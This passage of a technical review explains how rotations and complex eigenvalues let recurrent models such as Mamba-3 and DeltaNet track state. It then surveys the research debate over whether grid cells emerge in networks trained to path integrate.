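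Here a sets the decay and ν the frequency of oscillation. If a spring has enough friction, it returns to rest without swinging. Liang and Song compared Mamba-3 with two such versions, critically damped and overdamped, which still had two coupled numbers but no oscillation. They also tried a fixed rotation and no rotation. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100, the scores were:

| Recurrence | Parity | Modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
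|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation set by each token | 100 | 95 | 96 |
| Fixed rotation | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| No rotation | 3 | 1 | 49 |
| Critically damped | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Overdamped | 3 | 1 | 82 |

The parity and modulo 3 scores fit the theory well. The overdamped score of 82 on arithmetic is harder to explain. Perhaps the matrices for different tokens have different eigenvectors. A product of such matrices can rotate the state even if no single matrix does.

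A model with input-dependent recurrence has no single frequency response. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) notes that Mamba can use a different transition matrix at every step. In Mamba-3, the total rotation between two tokens is the sum of the angles set by the tokens after the first, up to and including the second, so it depends on the text as well as the distance.

When a recurrent network computes parity, its frequency spectrum can be misleading. The eigenvalue of −1 has a period of two, counted in ones rather than tokens. If the bits are fair coin tosses, so are the parities. Their spectrum over token position is therefore flat on average, even though the model computes them with a perfect rotation.

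It is less clear what the rotations do for ordinary text. Liang and Song showed that two pretrained versions of Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion parameters depend on their rotations. When they set all the angles to zero, perplexity on books cut to 64,000 tokens rose from about 21 to 851 in one version and 309 in the other. Without rotations, the information already in the state aligned more closely with each new update, and the state grew larger, so the rotations may help to stop old and new information from piling up. The rotations used for writing to the state and reading from it also have to match. When Liang and Song removed the rotation over only the last 100 tokens, perplexity in the first version rose to 186 if they changed only the writing, 251 if they changed only the reading, and 43 if they changed both.

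Models trained without rotation did much better than models that had it removed after training. Liang and Song trained models of two sizes from scratch, with and without rotation, and both kinds remained stable on texts longer than those seen in training. Rotation lowered perplexity slightly. On a set of long-context tasks, it raised the larger model's score from 10.6 to 13.2 but lowered the smaller model's from 9.8 to 9.5.

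### Eigenvalues don't record the order

Given three objects in a row, one matrix swaps the first two and another swaps the last two. Both have the eigenvalues 1, 1 and −1, so we can't tell from the eigenvalues which swap a matrix performs. Doing one swap after the other moves all three objects round a cycle, and the product of their matrices has the complex eigenvalues of a 120° rotation. Changing the order of the swaps reverses the cycle but leaves these eigenvalues the same.

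The difference lies in the eigenvectors. Diagonal matrices all share the same ones, so multiplying them in any order gives the same result. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues prove in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) that, at finite precision, a single diagonal layer can track a group only if the order of its operations doesn't matter, even when the layer has complex eigenvalues and input-dependent matrices. Two layers can in principle track rearrangements of three objects, but in their experiments models with several layers often failed to learn tasks of this kind. The rotations in Mamba-3 also share their eigenvectors, according to *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026).

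DeltaNet's transition matrices don't have to share eigenvectors. If their eigenvalues can go down to −1, each matrix can be a reflection, and two reflections make a rotation by twice the angle between their mirrors. In experiments by Grazzi and colleagues, a single layer of this kind fully learned to track five objects when each input either swapped two of them or changed nothing.

In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) fit both reflections into one step by modifying Kimi Delta Attention, a DeltaNet relative used in several recent language models. In the original, the matrices have only real eigenvalues because one of their two factors, a set of gates, is never negative. Siems and colleagues let the gates go down to −1 and the other factor be a full reflection, which makes pairs of complex eigenvalues possible. They prove that one layer can then track all rearrangements of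 three or four objects. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, however, the modified version gave about the same results as the original.

### Nonlinear networks

Most older recurrent networks pass the state through a nonlinear function at every step, for example

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + input)

Eigenvalues then describe only small movements around a particular state. Near a fixed point h*, where the state would stay put, each step multiplies a small deviation by the Jacobian, with entries

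Jᵢⱼ = (1 − hᵢ*²) Wᵢⱼ

At rest, where every hᵢ* is zero, this is W. But the incoming weights of a unit whose activation is 0.8 are scaled to 36% of their value, so the same weights can give quite different eigenvalues at another fixed point.

Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 50 units to respond to pulses on two inputs. The tasks were AND, OR, XOR and a flip-flop (a one-bit memory), and more than 20 networks were trained for each combination of task and type of starting weights. Most eigenvalues of W stayed inside the unit circle, but a few moved outside it. In a linear network, the eigenvalues outside the circle would make the activity grow forever. Here the tanh function limits the growth, and the units settle into constant activity or a steady oscillation.

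In over 70% of the AND and XOR networks, at least three eigenvalues lay outside the circle, usually one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. In about 10% of networks, all the eigenvalues outside it were real. When an AND network received a single pulse and had to keep its output at zero, its units might oscillate in a way that cancelled out, hold constant levels that cancelled out, or become inactive. All three solve the task, so oscillation isn't required.

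The starting weights explain some of the complex pairs. When Jarne started with an orthogonal matrix, whose eigenvalues all lie on the unit circle, most OR networks ended with a real eigenvalue and a complex pair outside the circle. With ordinary random weights, most ended with only one real eigenvalue outside it. Networks with both kinds generally used the real eigenvalue to respond to pulses and left the complex pair mostly unused.

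Even in a linear network, eigenvalues can miss large short-term changes. Consider

```
0.9  5
0    0.8
```

The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, yet a state that starts at (0, 1) grows before it fades. Its first number climbs to 13.5 by the sixth step and then falls. Plotted over 40 steps, this looks like half a cycle of a slow wave, although both eigenvalues have an angle of zero. If the off-diagonal 5 were 0, the eigenvalues would be the same but the state would only fade.

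This happens in non-normal matrices, whose eigenvectors are not all at right angles. Jarne found that all the trained networks were at least slightly non-normal. In every network, the largest eigenvalue of (W + Wᵀ)/2 was above 1, a condition under which some starting states grow before they settle. Measuring non-normality alongside the eigenvalues helps show when a slow swing might be only a transient.

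### Networks that switch rhythms

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 neurons each to produce four rhythms, named after brain waves. A brief pulse indicated which rhythm to produce, and the network then had to sustain it for several seconds without further input. Training rewarded a higher share of power in the correct frequency band, measured on the neurons' average activity. A peak in that band is therefore expected, but training did not specify how the neurons should produce it.

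Each neuron also had a trainable time constant, which sets how quickly it responds. Yamaguti and Nakamura froze some neurons at their average activity, which removed their oscillation but kept their constant effect on the others:

| Rhythm | Correlation between time constant and amplitude | Power left, fastest 10% frozen | Power left, slowest 10% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta, 4–7 Hz | −0.15 | Little or none | Little or none |
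| Alpha, 8–13 Hz | −0.43 | 0% | 40% |
| Beta, 14–29 Hz | −0.68 | 0% | 79% |
| Gamma, 30–50 Hz | −0.82 | 0% | 96% |

A small group of fast neurons produced most of the beta and gamma rhythms, while neurons of all speeds took part in theta. Theta collapsed when the fast neurons were frozen, but freezing a random 10% of neurons also stopped or greatly weakened it, so the collapse doesn't show that fast neurons have a special role in theta. The same trend from theta to gamma appeared when training started from other time constants.

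The networks switched between rhythms in three ways. Going from theta to gamma mostly changed which neurons were oscillating. Between beta and gamma, many of the same neurons oscillated, but the average activity across the network shifted. Yamaguti and Nakamura examined this shift in one network where the two groups overlapped strongly. They found a fixed point near the average activity of each rhythm and computed the Jacobian's eigenvalues there:

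| Rhythm | Frequency from the eigenvalues | Size of the eigenvalues | Frequency when running freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 27.7 Hz | 1.008 | 26.6 Hz |
| Gamma | 34.4 Hz | 1.011 | 32.0 Hz |

Both sizes are slightly above 1, so small oscillations grow until the tanh function limits them. The eigenvalues predict the resulting frequencies to within about 2.5 Hz, even though they strictly apply only to small oscillations. The weights are identical in both cases, so the eigenvalues of the weight matrix alone couldn't predict two rhythms. Changing only the tanh slopes from their beta values to their gamma values moved the predicted frequency smoothly from one band to the other.

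The third way changed the timing of the oscillations. In 13 of the 20 networks, neurons kept on average more than a tenth of their alpha amplitude when the network switched from alpha to beta. In one of these networks, the neurons' average alpha amplitude roughly doubled, yet the alpha rhythm almost vanished from the network's average activity because the neurons' oscillations cancelled out. A researcher would miss this rhythm by averaging the activations before taking a Fourier transform, but would find it by adding up the power of each neuron. In the other seven networks, the neurons' own alpha oscillations shrank, so the task alone didn't determine the mechanism.

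### A clock built into each unit

In the rhythm-switching networks, the frequencies came from learned connections between neurons. The Phased LSTM, which Neil, Pfeiffer and Liu introduced in 2016, instead gives each unit its own clock. The clock opens and closes a gate, and the unit can update its state freely only while the gate is open. For a unit with period τ and starting offset s, the position in the cycle at time t is

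φ(t) = [(t − s) mod τ] / τ

The gate opens and closes during the first part of each cycle and stays nearly shut for the rest. Training can adjust the period, the offset and the fraction of the cycle for which the gate is open, but the clock runs the same way whatever the input.

A Phased LSTM unit with a period of 50 steps makes its main updates every 50 steps, even if nothing in the data repeats. Its activation needn't have a spectral peak at that period. If the unit held a new random value for each stretch of 50 steps, its spectrum would have a gap there, because a wave of that length averages to zero over each stretch. The rhythm would show up in the sizes of the step-to-step changes. An untrained Phased LSTM has the same kind of rhythm, so only a consistent shift in the periods during training could suggest that the network had learned something about timing in the data.

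## Grid cells in networks trained to track location

Recurrent networks can also develop units that become active at regular intervals across a room. Researchers look for these units in networks trained on path integration, which means working out a location by adding up movements. An animal that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north can in principle tell, without landmarks, that it is 5 metres from where it started. Errors also add up, so the estimate gets worse on longer journeys.

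Mammals probably track their location with the help of grid cells, neurons in a brain area called the medial entorhinal cortex. A grid cell fires at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers call the pattern hexagonal because each place has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The lattices of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Each rat has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, fire at only one or a few places.

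The modules resemble the frequencies in modular addition. Each module represents places one full period apart identically, so distinguishing them takes several modules with different spacings. A step of a given length and direction shifts the position within a module by the same amount wherever the animal is, just as adding a given number rotates a point around a circle by a fixed angle. So a network with grid cells could path integrate by doing modular addition in two dimensions.

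In early models of grid cells, interference between oscillations inside a neuron produced a rhythm in time, and the models derived the spatial pattern from that rhythm. According to *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024), later versions needed an unrealistically large number of networks. Other researchers set the connections of recurrent networks by hand to produce a hexagonal pattern. These networks track location well by adding up movements, but they can't explain why a brain would use hexagons. Training a network to track location and examining what it learns seemed a fairer test.

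### The grid score

To look for grid cells, researchers divide the floor into small squares and average a unit's activity in each one. They then compare this map with copies of itself shifted by every distance and direction. For a grid cell, the result has a peak in the centre and a ring of six peaks around it. Rotating the ring by 60° or 120° puts peaks on top of peaks, while rotating it by 30°, 90° or 150° puts them on top of gaps. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, define the score as

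grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

where r₆₀ is the correlation between the ring and a copy rotated by 60°. If the first two correlations are 0.8 and 0.7 and the others are −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the score is 0.7 − (−0.1) = 0.8.

A map can get a high score without repeating. Suppose a unit has just three bumps, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The shifts that move one bump onto another are the three sides of the triangle, each in both directions, and these six shifts form a regular hexagon. A random smooth map of a small room has only a few bumps, so some maps will score well by chance. Sorscher and colleagues therefore compared trained units with filtered noise, meaning random mixtures of waves with at most 2.5 cycles across the map.

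### The first trained networks

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 100 units to compute x and y coordinates from speed and direction. Some units became active at locations that formed a regular lattice, although nothing in the input was periodic. Others were active in parallel bands or along a wall. The lattices repeated only a few times across the room, and their shape depended on the shape of the room. They were rectangular in square rooms and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal rooms. Real grid cells keep their triangular lattice in square rooms, though Cueva and Wei point out that the rats in those recordings had probably been in rooms of other shapes.

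Also in 2018, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network. It contained an LSTM followed by a layer trained with dropout, which switched off a random half of the layer's units at each training step. The network was trained to output the activities of simulated place cells rather than coordinates. Each place cell was most active near one location.

Sorscher and colleagues later found that the units in this network scored no higher than filtered noise. When they removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk out of the room, the units' activity usually stayed at its boundary value. Their simpler network, trained with non-negative activity and a small penalty on large weights, produced much clearer hexagonal patterns and could path integrate beyond the walls.

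### How the target produces hexagons

In an earlier paper, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had explained why networks learn these different patterns. They trained an LSTM, a simple recurrent network, and a one-layer network that received place-cell activity directly and never path integrated. All three learned the same kinds of map:

| Target place cells | Can units go below zero? | Learned maps |
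|---|---|---|
| Broad bumps | Yes | Square grids |
| Bumps with an inhibitory surround | Yes | Irregular patterns |
| Bumps with an inhibitory surround | No | Hexagonal grids |

A surround is a ring of reduced activity around the bump. The theory explains the table in five steps:

1. The network has to reproduce the place-cell activities from weighted sums of its units' activities. The most useful map g for a single unit is the one that captures the most variance, so it is the first principal component of the targets. Training makes it grow according to dg/dt = −λg + Σg, where the matrix Σ records how similar the target activities are at each pair of locations.
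2. If the place cells cover the floor evenly, Σ is shift-invariant. Its eigenvectors are therefore waves, apart from some distortion near the walls. In two dimensions these are parallel bands across the floor, and each grows at a rate that depends on its power in the bump of a single place cell.
3. The bump is round, so the direction of a wave makes no difference. The fastest-growing waves form a ring in the two-dimensional frequency spectrum.
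4. Without a surround, the bump has most of its power at low frequencies, so the ring is small. A room of limited size allows few waves there, mainly ones parallel to the walls, and these add up to a square grid. With a surround, the ring is larger and the network can mix any of the waves on it.
5. A penalty on negative activity decides between the mixtures. Its effect depends on the average of g³, which is nonzero only if the map contains three waves whose frequency vectors add up to zero. On a ring, these vectors must point 120° apart, and the three sets of bands add up to a hexagonal grid.

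Three equally strong waves that form a hexagonal map add up to values between −1.5 and 3, while two at right angles form a square map with values between −2 and 2. If we scale both maps to a variance of 1, the hexagonal map falls 1.22 below its average and the square map falls 2 below. Adding a smaller constant is therefore enough to make the hexagonal map non-negative.

Steps 1 and 2 use the same mathematics as phantom oscillations in PCA. The main difference is that merely smooth data favour the slowest waves, whereas a surround favours waves of a particular length. The researcher who chooses the target therefore also chooses the period. Suppose the bump has width σ, the surround is twice as wide, and the two cancel on average. In a very large room, the power at frequency k is then proportional to

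[e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²)]²

This peaks at k = 0.96/σ, which gives a hexagonal grid with a spacing of about 7.5σ. A width of σ = 12 cm would give a spacing of about 91 cm.

### Eleven thousand networks

To find out how often path integration leads to grid cells, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks. They varied the architecture, activation function, training algorithm and target. They counted a network as a path integrator if its average error was under 10 cm in a room 2.2 metres wide, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had possible grid cells.

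The target made most of the difference:

| Target | Did grids appear? |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, Cartesian or polar | No |
| Gaussian bumps | No |
| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | No |
| Difference of Gaussians, heights chosen to suit the theory | One run in 1,086 matched the next row |
| Difference of softmaxes | Yes, at suitable widths |

In the exceptional run, two copies of the network with the same settings but different random seeds had poor grids.

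The last three targets all subtract a wide bump from a narrow one. The difference of softmaxes first scales each bump so that its total over all the place cells is one, which makes the two cancel on average. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Sorscher's group and others had described their target as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, while their code used softmaxes. (The 2023 paper describes the softmax version.) Using equal heights removes the ring. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre and equally high, it has four times the volume, so the difference has a large average value. The constant pattern then has about 100 times the power of the strongest wave on the ring.

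Unlike real grid cells, the grid units in almost every run had only one spacing, so they did not form separate modules, and that spacing increased with the width of the target. Grids also disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells, with several bumps per cell and widths from 6 cm to 1 metre, though these networks path integrated just as accurately.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not choose the 11,000 networks at random, so the share with grids doesn't estimate how likely grids are in general. But they concentrated their search around settings already known to produce grids, which strengthens the evidence that grids are rare.

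Another argument for the trained networks was that they predict the activity of real neurons. In an earlier study, they predicted recordings from mice almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the networks' activity varies along many dimensions, which gives a regression more independent signals to combine. In five architectures, the more dimensions a network used, the better its predictions. Sorscher and colleagues (2023) found that even random maps, matched only to the averages and covariances of real neurons, predicted rat recordings about as well as another rat's neurons did. A good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network computes location the way a brain does.

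### When grids should appear

Sorscher's group replied in 2022 that their theory already contained these results. In their 2023 paper, they name both non-negative activity and a surround as essential for hexagonal grids, so their theory predicts that most of the targets in the table will fail. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group also argued in their reply that Gaussian targets can, with the right settings, produce lattices, and that the difference of softmaxes is robust to changes in width.

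Schaeffer and colleagues tested both claims. The new code for Gaussian targets produced lattices, but they were square and came from a more complex network with 50% dropout. With less dropout, the lattices disappeared, while path integration remained accurate. The evidence for robustness covered only widths from 11 to 13 cm. Between 8 and 20 cm, grids were still highly sensitive to the width, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

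They also found a problem with the last step of the theory. Making activity non-negative raised the scores for hexagonal symmetry, but it raised those for square symmetry even more, and the same networks contained both kinds of lattice. The theory is therefore better at predicting when grids won't appear than when they will. Networks develop grids only when the target's spectrum has a ring, and many don't develop them even then.

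Both groups agree that the form of the target matters, but they disagree about what follows. In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review of theories about why grid cells exist, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) think the need for particular settings is not fatal, because the brain could use those settings. They think the surround is a greater problem, because plain Gaussian bumps describe real place cells better.

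The one-layer network had no velocity input, so it is the clearest evidence that the hexagons don't come from path integration. But path integration does seem to affect the grids' orientation. Dorrell and Whittington report that hexagonal maps learned without it fall into two groups, oriented 30° apart. Grids in models that also path integrate share one orientation, like the cells in a real module.

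A shared orientation helps with tracking movement. If all the lattices are shifted copies of one another, a step north always moves the activity from a given cell to the same next cell. If their orientations differ, the next cell also depends on where the animal is.

### Grids without place-cell targets

Other objectives produce hexagons without relying on a surround. One of them, conformal isometry, asks that equal small steps on the floor cause equal changes in the network's activity g, whatever their direction:

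‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖

The constant s sets the scale. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) obtained hexagonal maps this way, with a model that tracked its location almost exactly for 30 steps. Schaeffer and colleagues say that Xu's networks had Gaussian targets and learned no lattices without the isometry term. But Dorrell and Whittington describe the targets in this line of work as differences of Gaussians, which would make the work less independent of the earlier results.

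Pettersen and colleagues used a version without place cells. They compared pairs of locations and weighted each pair by e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them, so only nearby pairs mattered. Dorrell and Whittington show that this again selects a band of frequencies. A wave much longer than σ hardly changes over the distances that count, while a very short one makes neighbouring locations too different. The best wavelength lies in between, so the grid spacing depends on σ, which the researcher still chooses.

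In 2023 several of the critics, including Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, reported a self-supervised network with several modules. By Dorrell and Whittington's account, its training combined conformal isometry with a limit on activity and a term that separates the representations of different locations. For two locations with activities g and g′, this term depends on

e^(−‖g − g′‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is a distance between activities rather than physical locations. Once the activities at two locations are far enough apart, separating them further brings almost no benefit, so training concentrates on locations whose activities are still similar. Objectives without this saturation keep rewarding further separation even when the activities are already distinct. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that develop several modules without having them built in, this one and their own, and both use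 a saturating term.

They also computed the best non-negative code for location under different conditions. With few neurons, the results were:

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| No saturation | Place cells | One grid module |
| Saturation | Cells with several irregularly placed fields | Several grid modules |

When there were more neurons than locations, place cells were best in all four cases. The review concludes that grid cells encode location efficiently, but that they are the most efficient code only if it must also support path integration.

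A network can learn to path integrate without grid cells. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) describes a trained model that does so with other kinds of spatial cell. A hexagonal map also isn't evidence that a network path integrates, since the one-layer network had such maps without path integrating.

### Do the grid cells track the movement?

The hand-built models specify a mechanism by which grid cells could track location. Neurons lie on a sheet, and their connections keep a pattern of activity bumps stable. A second population, called conjunctive cells, fires only when the animal is at a point on the cell's lattice and facing the cell's preferred direction. Each grid cell excites the conjunctive cells that share its lattice, and each conjunctive cell excites grid cells whose lattices are shifted in its preferred direction. When the animal walks north,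 the conjunctive cells that prefer north are more active than the others, which moves the bumps north.

Brains contain conjunctive cells, and connections estimated from recordings show the expected shift. Yet Dorrell and Whittington point out that no trained model has reported this mechanism. Many of the models can't have it, because they use a separate weight matrix for each movement:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

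In these models, velocity changes the weights instead of activating particular cells.

Standard recurrent networks take velocity as an input, so they could learn the mechanism. Sorscher and colleagues (2023) looked for something like it in a network with 4,096 units, arranging the units on a sheet by the positions of their lattices and examining the connections. On average, units excited their neighbours and inhibited units further away, as in the hand-built models. The combined effect of all the units also pushed the activity in the right direction. But the units didn't form separate groups for different directions, and most had little directional bias in their connections. The trained network therefore resembles the hand-built ones only in the combined effect of many units.

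The population activity of these units formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A lattice repeats in two directions, so two angles give a position within one repeat, and two angles also specify a point on a torus. Sorscher and colleagues found no torus in filtered noise, so smoothness alone does not explain this structure. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) also proposes a population-level theory of grid cells. Band cells, which are active in parallel stripes, can also produce a torus, without hexagonal cells. Each band cell follows a single wave, so two sets with stripes in different directions supply the two angles.

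Removing units from trained networks has given conflicting results about which cells matter. Sorscher and colleagues found that removing the units with the highest grid scores made path integration much worse, while removing those with the lowest scores had little effect. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained the same kind of network in three simulated environments and found that removing units with high grid scores did about as much damage as removing random units.

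The important units in the network were 604 cells, mostly band-like, that together formed a torus. Only 56 of them were among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance. Removing 200 of these cells broke down the torus and made the network almost unable to path integrate, whereas removing 200 random units left the torus intact.

The two experiments differed in both training and controls. Sorscher and colleagues compared high-scoring units with low-scoring ones, while Schøyen and colleagues compared them with randomly chosen ones, which include some of the band-like cells. Running all of these ablations on the same networks would show whether the training or the choice of controls explains the disagreement.

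Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced the flow of information by cutting connections between groups of units. Velocity reached the band cells first, band and grid cells then path integrated together, and the grid cells provided the location. Dorrell and Whittington interpret this as the network solving two one-dimensional problems, with one set of band cells for each direction, and building grid cells from the bands because the training target favours hexagons. If so, the waves are part of the algorithm in these networks, while the hexagonal maps may mostly serve to read out the result.

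The evidence that grid cells themselves contribute to path integration is stronger in animals. Damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration but affects many kinds of cell. A more selective experiment removed a type of receptor from this region in mice. The grid cells lost their regular firing while other spatial cells kept theirs, and the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence specific and strong. Sorscher and colleagues, who cite the same experiment, consider the question open because grid cells are so hard to disturb without affecting other cells.

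Researchers can run a more precise test in trained networks because they can change any unit's activity directly. They could move the activity a set distance around the torus by changing only the band cells, then only the grid cells, and check each time whether the network's later location estimates shift by the matching distance.
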